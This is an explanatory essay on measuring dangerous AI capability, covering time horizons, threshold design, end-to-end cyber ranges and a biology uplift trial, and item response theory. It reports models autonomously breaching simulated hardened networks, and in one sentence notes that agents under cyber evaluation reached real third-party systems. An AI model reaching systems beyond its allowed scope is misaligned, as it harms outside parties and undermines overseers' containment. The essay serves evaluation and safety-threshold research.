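# Measuring dangerous AI capability without a human yardstick

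## Why measure AI without a human yardstick

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or taking over the research that produces the next model. The results inform safety policies, which state in advance what a company or regulator will do once a model has such capabilities. These policies need a threshold for action and a scale on which to set it. Many current scales compare the model with people, for example by whether it is as good as an expert, could replace a researcher, or can finish a job that would take a programmer a day. Researchers have also built scales whose units come from the tasks themselves or from other AI models. It is still unclear whether these scales give better danger thresholds, and how much harder they are to understand.

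### Kinds of threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires some action, such as tighter security or a delayed release. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that someone will accept, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets one at 10^25 arithmetic operations. Compute is easy to check from training records but is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Risk is what people care about, but no test measures it directly. Capability thresholds are a compromise, and any flaw in how capability is measured also makes the threshold less reliable.

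A capability threshold is human-indexed if it compares the model with human performance, human time or human jobs. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had one at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Forecasters use similar thresholds. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places its "Superhuman AI Researcher" roughly where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than keep the world's best human team but have no AI. Anthropic also has a threshold for the pace of progress, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, paraphrases as enough acceleration to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its models had not reached it, but Ajeya Cotra of the testing nonprofit METR, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating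 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks they probably have.

### The time horizon

METR also produced the best-known human-indexed measure. It was a response to saturation, which occurs when the best models score so high on a test that it no longer separates them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and they can hardly go higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. When a harder exam replaces the old one, nobody can say how scores on the two relate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed human working time as a common unit.

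METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR first pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The suite, as METR (2026) described it in March, holds about 230 tasks in some 80 families, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The model then tries each task several times, and each try counts as a pass or a fail. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in simplified form is

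$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t = h$ the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is one half. By Lee's account GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes, GPT-5 about 3 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, about 12 hours.

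These numbers measure a model together with its harness (the tools, memory, prompts and number of attempts that the test software gives it). They also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. METR does this on a small practice set, where staff choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability before running the main set. When METR (2026) switched test software in January, it ran five models through the same tasks on both systems. OpenAI's o3 scored 94 minutes on the old system and 78 on the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 122 and 164. Those gaps are well within the margins of error, although two of the five models, including o3, did score significantly higher on the old system. Any test of a model has this problem, so it isn't an argument for or against human baselines.

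### What goes wrong with human baselines

AI ability varies from task to task, so "human level" is not a single point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents complete research work on their own. They succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing the code that serves finished models to users. These tasks all belong to one occupation, so whether the agents are "as good as a researcher" depends on how much weight each part of the job gets, and the threshold's wording does not specify the weights.

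Measuring in hours does not avoid this problem. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So tasks that take humans about the same time differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Difficulty also doesn't rise steadily with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

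Unevenness matters for safety because a model may not need every human skill to do what a threshold guards against. Chess programs probably still lacked much of a grandmaster's feel for a position when they beat the best grandmasters, but they made up for it by search. METR's November 2026 update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a threshold requires models to fully replace a researcher, that one weakness could keep them from crossing it, however much they speed up the coding.

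A human yardstick also depends on which humans are tested. METR's are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience, mostly from highly ranked universities, who start each task with little or no background on it. METR thinks they probably take longer than an expert would in an ordinary job. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the sample exceedingly small and biased, drawn from the testers' own peers. The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which computes horizons by a different method, calculates that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 35.9 minutes if better-motivated people did about twice as well as METR's on the longest tasks.

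The most useful reanalysis is *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), which carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final figures. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people moves horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reading of 12 hours could as easily have been 5 or 28. Counting the humans who tried and failed raises horizons by 28 to 47%. But the time in which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. If all the human times are off by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by the same proportion and the slope of the trend doesn't change. This is reassuring for forecasters, who want the slope, but much less so for anyone setting a threshold, because a threshold is set at a particular horizon and the error shifts the horizons themselves.

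A comparison with people also stops being informative once models surpass them. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines an evaluator in 1970 who asks grandmasters to grade a chess program's moves. The method works for decades but starts to fail by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters prefer are not always the ones that win. A decade later, the grades are meaningless. The same could happen in medicine. If a model finds a cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see one, a test based on radiologists' labels would count the answer as wrong and give the better model a lower score. The problem is worst where, unlike with a mathematical proof or a car crash, nobody can check the outcome independently.

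Time horizons have no such ceiling in principle, since there can always be a longer task, but someone has to do that task first to measure how long it takes a human. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the earlier version, but only 5 had measured human times, down from 6. The other 26 relied on estimates. Lee estimates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and doubts that many experienced programmers would take four weeks off from their jobs to do it.

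The shortage makes the results imprecise. METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have put the estimate at 8 hours or at 20. Since May 2026, METR has labelled estimates above 16 hours on its January suite unreliable. The November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, but Newsroom America reports that their lengths are estimates. In METR's write-up of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

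### The case for comparing with people anyway

Some of these faults can be remedied without giving up the comparison with humans. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. A large sample of people, representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, would do the same tasks under the same conditions and with the same tools. Each system's profile would then show the percentage of people it outperforms on each faculty.

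This approach deals well with two of the complaints. A profile can show that a system is strong at one thing and weak at another without forcing a single verdict, and a stated population specifies which humans the system is compared with. The approach does little about the ceiling, because a system at the 99th percentile on everything can improve tenfold and its scores will barely move. Burnell and colleagues concede that no practical sample will capture the full range of human ability. Their choice of population also suits their purpose of tracking progress towards general intelligence better than it suits setting a danger line. Outperforming most adults with a secondary education at problem solving is weak evidence about whether a system could help a trained biologist make a pathogen. They acknowledge that profiles are no substitute for testing a system from start to finish on the work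 it will actually do.

The better argument for human comparison is that people understand it. An official who has never heard of a logistic curve knows what a day's work is. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, says in The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* that METR's evaluations have "escaped containment" and reached audiences well beyond Silicon Valley. A scale with no everyday unit probably wouldn't have spread that far. It is also easier to see why a threshold is worrying when it is stated in human terms. It is fairly obvious what changes when a company no longer needs its researchers, while a score of 160 on some index would need explaining.

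Still, a familiar unit is easy to misread. METR warns on its page that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work unattended, and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a professional's day of work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the chart badly overstates what AI does inside real companies. OpenAI's figures give him some support. In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range on their own, eight months after METR had credited another company's model with a 12-hour horizon. The two numbers come from different tasks and different models, and real work is messier than METR's self-contained problems. But an official who took "12 hours" at face value would have expected much more than 46%.

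### Scales built from tasks and models

Chess shows what the alternative looks like. Nobody today measures a chess engine by asking grandmasters about its moves. The engines play one another, and each gets a rating from its results. If one engine's rating is $d$ points above another's, the standard Elo formula gives its expected score per game, with a draw as half a point, as

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

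so equal engines expect half a point each and a lead of 400 points is worth about 0.91. This is the same curve as METR's, with an opponent's strength where METR has human time. No human appears in it, and it works as well far above the world champion as below. Manheim credits such contests with showing that engines did not pull far ahead of the best humans until around a decade after Deep Blue's victory. This is a model-centric scale, one whose units come from tasks or from other AI models.

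Chess is an easy case, though, because its rules determine who wins. Most dangerous capabilities have no opponent or final score to measure them by, and four methods are meant to provide a substitute. An end-to-end test has the system carry out a whole harmful scenario, or a safe stand-in for it. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the ability of many models and the difficulty of many questions together, on one scale. A demand profile uses a rubric to rate how much of each ability a task requires, so that testers can compare those requirements with a model's abilities. A composite index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number.

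All of these alternatives still depend on human judgement. Someone chooses the threat that an end-to-end test simulates and decides what counts as a safe stand-in. Someone also writes the rubrics and selects the benchmarks and questions, and that selection determines what "ability" means on the resulting scale. When a threshold is defined by comparison with humans, the judgement about people is explicit in the words "as good as an expert", so an outsider can at least argue with it. Each alternative raises the question of where people made those judgements and whether anyone outside the group that built the scale can still inspect them.

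## Building an end-to-end test from a threat model

An end-to-end test is the closest of the four methods to the actual harm. Testers don't need to know how well a person would do, but they have to make several practical choices, and some of these can greatly change the result.

### Thresholds that name an outcome

This kind of test suits an outcome-based threshold, which names a harmful result instead of a level of skill. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes the process. A developer lists the outcomes it considers intolerable, then the threat scenarios in which someone could misuse a model to cause them. It then tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning roughly that the scenario would be out of reach without the model. The Forum cites Meta's safety framework of February 2025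 as its example, and sees such thresholds as a possible link between capability and risk. One attraction is that the scenarios stay relevant even if each generation of models changes which skills matter, because an outcome such as a disabled hospital network remains just as harmful.

The Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes close to this form. A model reaches it if, without human intervention, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) and turn them into working attacks "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI classes this as a capability threshold and separately describes the harm as a catastrophe that a lone attacker could cause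 by hacking military or industrial systems. But the threshold describes a feat without using a person as the measure. Other levels in the same document are human-indexed. For example, a model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

Applying this threshold requires judging what counts as "many", "hardened" and "novel". In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached Critical, and *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious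 flaws in a browser component that had become public more recently. Astra did well on this test, and while doing it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

That is strong evidence that Astra can break well-defended software. It is less clear that a browser and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems, and outsiders cannot work out the verdict from the published results. Most of this evidence also covers only finding and exploiting flaws, not a whole attack from goal to damage. The verdict still had consequences, because the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's training, judged its new safeguards sufficient, and released the model on 3 September, according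 to its *Safety overview* (2026). The framework's wording may change, since OpenAI had already begun to rewrite it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### From threat to test

The first step is to name an actor, a target and a harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also requires a plausible causal path from the model to the harm, and an outcome that nobody could achieve with the tools of about 2021. The choice of actor affects the test's design most. A test for harm by a beginner with a chatbot needs beginners as participants, while a test for harm by an agent that works unattended needs only the agent and something to attack.

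Next, the testers break the scenario into steps. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, does this with attack trees, which are diagrams that show what must be true before each step can begin and which steps depend on which. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues for testing the whole chain because models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that tests of separate tasks underestimate the risk. These failures seem to show that such tests overestimate it, because a model that can't combine the tasks is less dangerous than its scores on them suggest.

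The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made the same change. It first used public hacking puzzles, in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and showed little of how defenders monitor a network. AISI therefore began designing its own tests from its risk models.

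A test can't attack a real company or make a real pathogen, so it needs a stand-in. For network attacks this is a cyber range, which AISI describes as a simulated network that experts build out of computers, services and weaknesses. In biology it can be a harmless organism. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners make a virus by having them make one that laboratories routinely use to carry genes into cells. Every such substitution leaves out part of the threat. The study's participants, unlike a real attacker, didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

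Completion needs a definition that leaves little room for argument. This is fairly easy on a simulated network, because software can check whether the model returned the right piece of data. In a laboratory, somebody has to choose a threshold. Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of their original figure after the study had ended, though before they knew which participants had used AI. The correction was legitimate, but it shows that whether a participant "made the virus" depended partly on the researchers' choice of threshold.

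The testers also fix the harness, the budget and the number of runs, preferably before they see any results, because a team that adds runs afterwards can shift the completion rate. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI used a standard agent loop with ordinary security tools for its best-known range. The software condensed the record of earlier work when it grew too long, and each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Finally, the testers record partial progress, because a test that counts only completions gives a score of zero both to a model that fails at the first step and to one that fails at the last.

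### The Last Ones and its successors

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, which testers can group into nine milestones. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. That estimate helps readers picture the task, but the scoring does not use it.

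In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 was next with an average of 16. A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint also solved "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved that range before. Mythos Preview's scores were still rising at the 100-million-token limit, so these results are lower bounds on what the models could do.

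The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 soon completed nearly all of The Last Ones. AISI had meanwhile spent five months on a harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a research company with much stronger security. AISI did not deliberately leave a route through it, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

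Two models completed AISI's hardened cyber range, AISI announced in December. GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra finished 11, with the twelfth lost to an infrastructure fault, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come close to finishing The Last Ones, never finished this range. AISI had told the models only the objective. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on earlier ranges, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). This result bears directly on the part of OpenAI's Critical level that covers novel attacks on hardened targets given only a goal, but it came three months after OpenAI had made its decision.

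The result needs several qualifications, which AISI discusses at length. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One of Windows' own defences was off because it clashed with the simulation software. AISI had also misconfigured the network, which let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to work towards. As a result, on the hardest test, the models skipped some early steps of what was meant to be an end-to-end attack.

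### Few runs and many steps

Ten runs give only an imprecise estimate of a success rate. The table shows exact 95% intervals, roughly the range of true success rates consistent with each result.

| Model | Range | Runs finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
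| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The newer checkpoint solved Cooling Tower, which the older one could not, and this is better evidence of improvement than the rise from 3 to 6 completions. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, somewhere near the middle of that range, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time.

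Failures give no more precise an estimate. A model that fails ten times out of ten may still have a true success rate as high as 31%. To be 95% confident that the rate is under 5%, testers would need 59 failures in a row. That many runs is affordable, at least for cyber ranges. The Decoder reports that one run with 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, so 59 runs would cost roughly $5,000. Anyone who wants to use a range to show that a model is *below* a threshold should probably pay for them.

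The length of the attack matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose that a model completes each step with probability $p$, that the steps are independent, and that one failure ends the run. Its chance of finishing all 32 steps is then

$$P(\text{finish}) = p^{32}$$

A per-step reliability of 96.3% gives a 30% chance of finishing, and 98.4% gives 60%. At 90% the model would finish about 3% of its runs, and at 99% about 72%. A gain of about two percentage points in the middle of that range therefore doubles the chance of finishing, but it requires cutting the failure rate per step by more than half, from 3.7% to 1.6%.

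This simple model does not fit AISI's results. With a 96.3% chance of success at each step, a run should complete about 18 steps on average before its first failure, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. Three of its ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged almost 18, while the formula predicts about 12 for a failed run. The failures seem to have come late, which suggests that Mythos Preview got through the early steps fairly reliably and then got stuck at a few hard ones. On Cooling Tower, the April version got stuck in the office network and never reached the industrial equipment, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack such equipment.

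In either case, the completion rate can jump with little warning. If the steps are alike, a slight overall improvement is enough, and if a few hard steps are the obstacle, one new skill may be enough to get past them. This is a serious drawback when a company wants advance warning of a threshold, and it is the best reason to record partial progress. Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through The Last Ones before any model had finished it. Zero Energy probably gives less warning, because a network with no planned route has no fixed list of steps to count.

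A completion rate is also a rate per attempt, and attackers can try again. If attempts are independent, a model that completes 30% of its runs has about an 83% chance of completing at least one of five. On an undefended range, retrying only uses more tokens. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and spoil the next one, or it might go unnoticed. A threshold of "30% completion" therefore means little without a specified number of attempts.

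### A laboratory trial with people in it

The trial by Hong and colleagues applies the same idea to a threat in which a person does the physical work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Nobody taught either group how to do the work, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know who had made them.

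The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The AI group did no better, but with nine successes in total the trial could hardly have detected a moderate benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually found, they calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

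They therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned to use. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with some harm or a substantial benefit, but they make a fivefold benefit on a typical task very unlikely. The difference between the groups was again clearer in partial progress than in completed tasks. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and it succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, about six days sooner.

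An earlier result from AISI looks very different. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. Both findings can be true, because writing a plan and carrying it out are different stages of the same scenario. Hong and colleagues' participants got usable instructions for growing cells but often got wrong sequences and materials when they asked about assembling DNA, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Models would have looked alarming if AISI's measure had been the threshold, but the 2025 models looked only modestly helpful when measured on completed laboratory work. Completed work is nearer to the harm, so that measure deserves more weight, although the models in the trial are now more than a year old and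 Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

The trial measures an outcome, and nobody judged whether a model was "as good as an expert". But the result reflects how these beginners used AI as well as what the models could do. Two-fifths of the group with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to look at, and participants with better training might have scored higher with the same models. The trial is therefore a realistic test of one threat, a novice with a chatbot, but a poor way to rank models. It also isn't fully end-to-end, because participants did the tasks separately and never had to join them into one continuous project.

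### What the directness costs

The great advantage of these tests is that even an official who has never seen a benchmark can understand a result like "The model took over the simulated network in every completed run." The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped to review Zero Energy's design, responded to the December results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. This method is the best candidate so far for setting a threshold that needs no human yardstick and that people outside the field can still understand.

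Validity is harder to establish, mostly because The Last Ones has no defenders. A model there is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the centre's Peter Haigh cautions that even the Zero Energy results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so nobody knows whether the range is easier or harder overall than a real attack.

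The obvious remedy is to add defenders. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND report by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), argues that relevant tests probably now need them, but that such tests cost much more to build and depend on the defenders' skill. A score against human defenders would depend on which humans they are, just as a time horizon depends on whose hours METR measured. Automated defenders would avoid that, but the score would then depend on the particular software used.

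Building the test accounts for most of the expense. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, but AISI took five months to build the range, and it separated the models for only one generation. Both Astra models finish every time, so only secondary measures such as time and money still distinguish them. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours. Containment now adds to the expense too, because agents under cyber evaluation reached real systems in 2026, including some that OpenAI acknowledges belonged to a third party.

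The test also depends on one scenario. Zero Energy is a small network with no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today, and a model that succeeds there might not succeed against a hospital or a power station. Failure is even harder to generalise from, because the model may have failed for a reason specific to the scenario or done less than it could. AISI doesn't estimate time horizons from its ranges because it had only two in May. A developer that wanted to cover the main threats would need many scenarios, each of which would take months to build.

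Even then, the results would not be in the same unit. Comparing a 60% completion rate on The Last Ones with a 5.2% rate in Hong and colleagues' laboratory can't show whether a model is more dangerous in cybersecurity or in biology, because both rates depend on how hard the testers made the scenario. The same is true within cybersecurity, where GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the end of one range and never finished another. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* proposes a way to score the difficulty of whole cyber operations, which might put such scenarios on one scale, but it is still at version 0.5 and covers only one kind of threat. Range results could also help calibrate a broader index of capability. For now, each end-to-end test measures one threat fairly directly, and comparing models across many tests of different difficulty requires a statistical method.

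## Fitting one scale to many models' answers

Schools have long had to compare pupils who sat different exams. If one pupil scores 70% on an easy exam and another scores 50% on a hard one, the percentages don't show who is better. Item response theory (IRT) can place both pupils on one scale, using only the record of who answered what correctly. When the test-takers are AI models, the calculation uses no data on human performance.

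### The formula

The raw material is a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. A cell holds 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a widely used version of IRT, each model has a single ability, $\theta$, and each question has a difficulty, $b$, and a slope, $a$. The chance that the model answers correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

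A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The slope sets how fast that chance rises with ability. A model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance if the slope is 1 and a 95% chance if it is 3. Elo ratings and METR's time horizons use the same curve. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes its method as an inversion of IRT, because METR gets a task's difficulty by timing people, whereas IRT infers it from which models succeed.

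A computer program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that make the observed table most probable. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), gives the procedure for the simplest case, in which every slope is 1. The program starts with all abilities and difficulties at zero. If a model has more right answers than the formula predicts, the program raises its estimate of that model's ability. If models fail a question more often than predicted, it raises its estimate of the question's difficulty. It repeats these adjustments until the predictions match the results.

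Unlike a percentage, an IRT score doesn't depend on which questions a model got. With slopes of 1, a model of ability 1 should answer 88% of questions at difficulty −1 correctly, but only 50% of those at difficulty 1. IRT should estimate an ability of about 1 from either set, despite the different percentages. This only works if the sets are linked. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) splits large benchmarks into subsets of at least 100 questions and links them through a group of models that answered all the subsets.

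### A worked example

Suppose that earlier fitting has settled three questions, each with slope 1, at difficulties −1, 0 and 1. A new model gets the first two right and the third wrong. If its answers are independent, the probability of this pattern at ability $\theta$ is

$$L(\theta) = P_1(\theta)\,P_2(\theta)\,\bigl(1 - P_3(\theta)\bigr)$$

The best estimate is the ability at which this product is largest. With slopes of 1, this is where the expected number of right answers equals the actual number, which is 2. At an ability of 0.8, the chances of a right answer on the three questions are about 86%, 69% and 45%. These add up to 2.00 expected right answers, so the estimate is about 0.8.

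Its precision depends on how much information each question carries about the model's ability:

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\bigl(1 - P_j(\theta)\bigr), \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j I_j(\theta)}}$$

The three questions contribute 0.12, 0.21 and 0.25, so the standard error is about 1.3. A 95% interval would run from roughly −1.8 to 3.4, wide enough to cover both a weak model and a very strong one.

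A model that failed the easiest question and passed the other two would also get 0.8, because only the total counts when the slopes are equal. When the slopes are unequal, it also matters which questions a model passes. If the slopes were 0.5, 1 and 2, a model that passed the two easier questions would get an ability of 0.5 and one that passed the two harder questions would get 1.9, although both score 67%. *Position* (2025), a paper on what evaluators should mean by "capability", warns that readers can easily misinterpret such differences if nobody tells them that ability isn't accuracy. The extra credit for passing the steepest question is reasonable if that question does separate strong models from weak ones. But any error in its slope affects the ability estimates of all the models that answered it.

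### Perfect scores

Now suppose the model gets all three questions right. The probability of that result is 61% at ability 2, 97% at ability 5 and 99.98% at ability 10. It keeps rising with ability, so there is no best-fitting ability. IRT therefore doesn't remove the ceiling of a saturated test.

Software often hides this by adding a prior, which is an assumption made before seeing the answers about how abilities are distributed. If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, the perfect score gives an estimated ability of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 1, and 1.9 with a standard deviation of 2. The answers are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. Adding a harder question works better. If the model also fails a question at difficulty 4, its estimated ability is 2.8 without any prior, though the standard error is still 1.6.

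Some published results seem to contradict this. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted IRT to six benchmarks, five of which mostly test how safely models respond. On one of them, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, yet their fitted abilities ranged from 1.2 to 6.1. But that benchmark has 1,000 questions, so a model scoring 95.7% gave 43 unsafe answers, while one scoring 99.9% gave 1. IRT stretched out a difference that the percentages already showed. At the top, a model's place depends on a few answers that an AI judge might have scored the other way.

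### Where the scale starts

Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, because the formula uses only the gap between them. Multiplying all abilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing every slope by 10 also leaves the predictions unchanged. The zero point and the unit are therefore arbitrary until someone fixes them. With a slope of 1, one unit equals about 174 Elo points.

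Truong and Koyejo list the usual ways of fixing the zero point, which include making the abilities average zero and pinning one question or model to a chosen value. Making the abilities average zero is risky when a regulator relies on a fixed threshold, because adding a model can shift every score. Suppose that three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and a regulator sets a threshold at 1. Adding a fourth model with an ability of 4 raises the average to 1, so every score falls by 1 to bring the average back to zero. The model that was on the threshold now scores 0, although its ability hasn't changed. Pinning the scale to named anchor models, as some composite indices do, prevents this.

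Pinning can't make the questions' difficulties independent of the models that took them. If the formula held perfectly, any group of models would produce the same difficulties apart from the zero point and unit. But Spagliardi and colleagues warn that difficulties and slopes are specific to the models they evaluated, not intrinsic to the questions. Changes in training may make chemistry questions easier relative to coding ones, and a scale fitted to older models would then misplace newer ones. Human exams have a similar problem, but a country's 16-year-olds are a recognisable population. For AI, as Truong and Koyejo point out, the population is whatever set of models researchers decided to test.

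### Choosing the next question

The information formula shows which questions are worth asking. A question tells the tester most about a model that has a 50% chance on it, and doubling the slope quadruples the information. Truong and Koyejo give a standard error of 0.3 as one possible point at which to stop a test. By the formula, reaching it takes this many questions:

| Model's chance on each question | Questions needed, slope 1 | Questions needed, slope 2 |
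|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 12 |
| 80% | 70 | 18 |
| 95% | 234 | 59 |
| 99% | 1,123 | 281 |

An adaptive test starts from a guess at the model's ability, asks the question that is most informative at that level, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats. It stops when the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out. Evaluators have to calibrate the questions on other models first, so the method can't be used on a brand-new benchmark.

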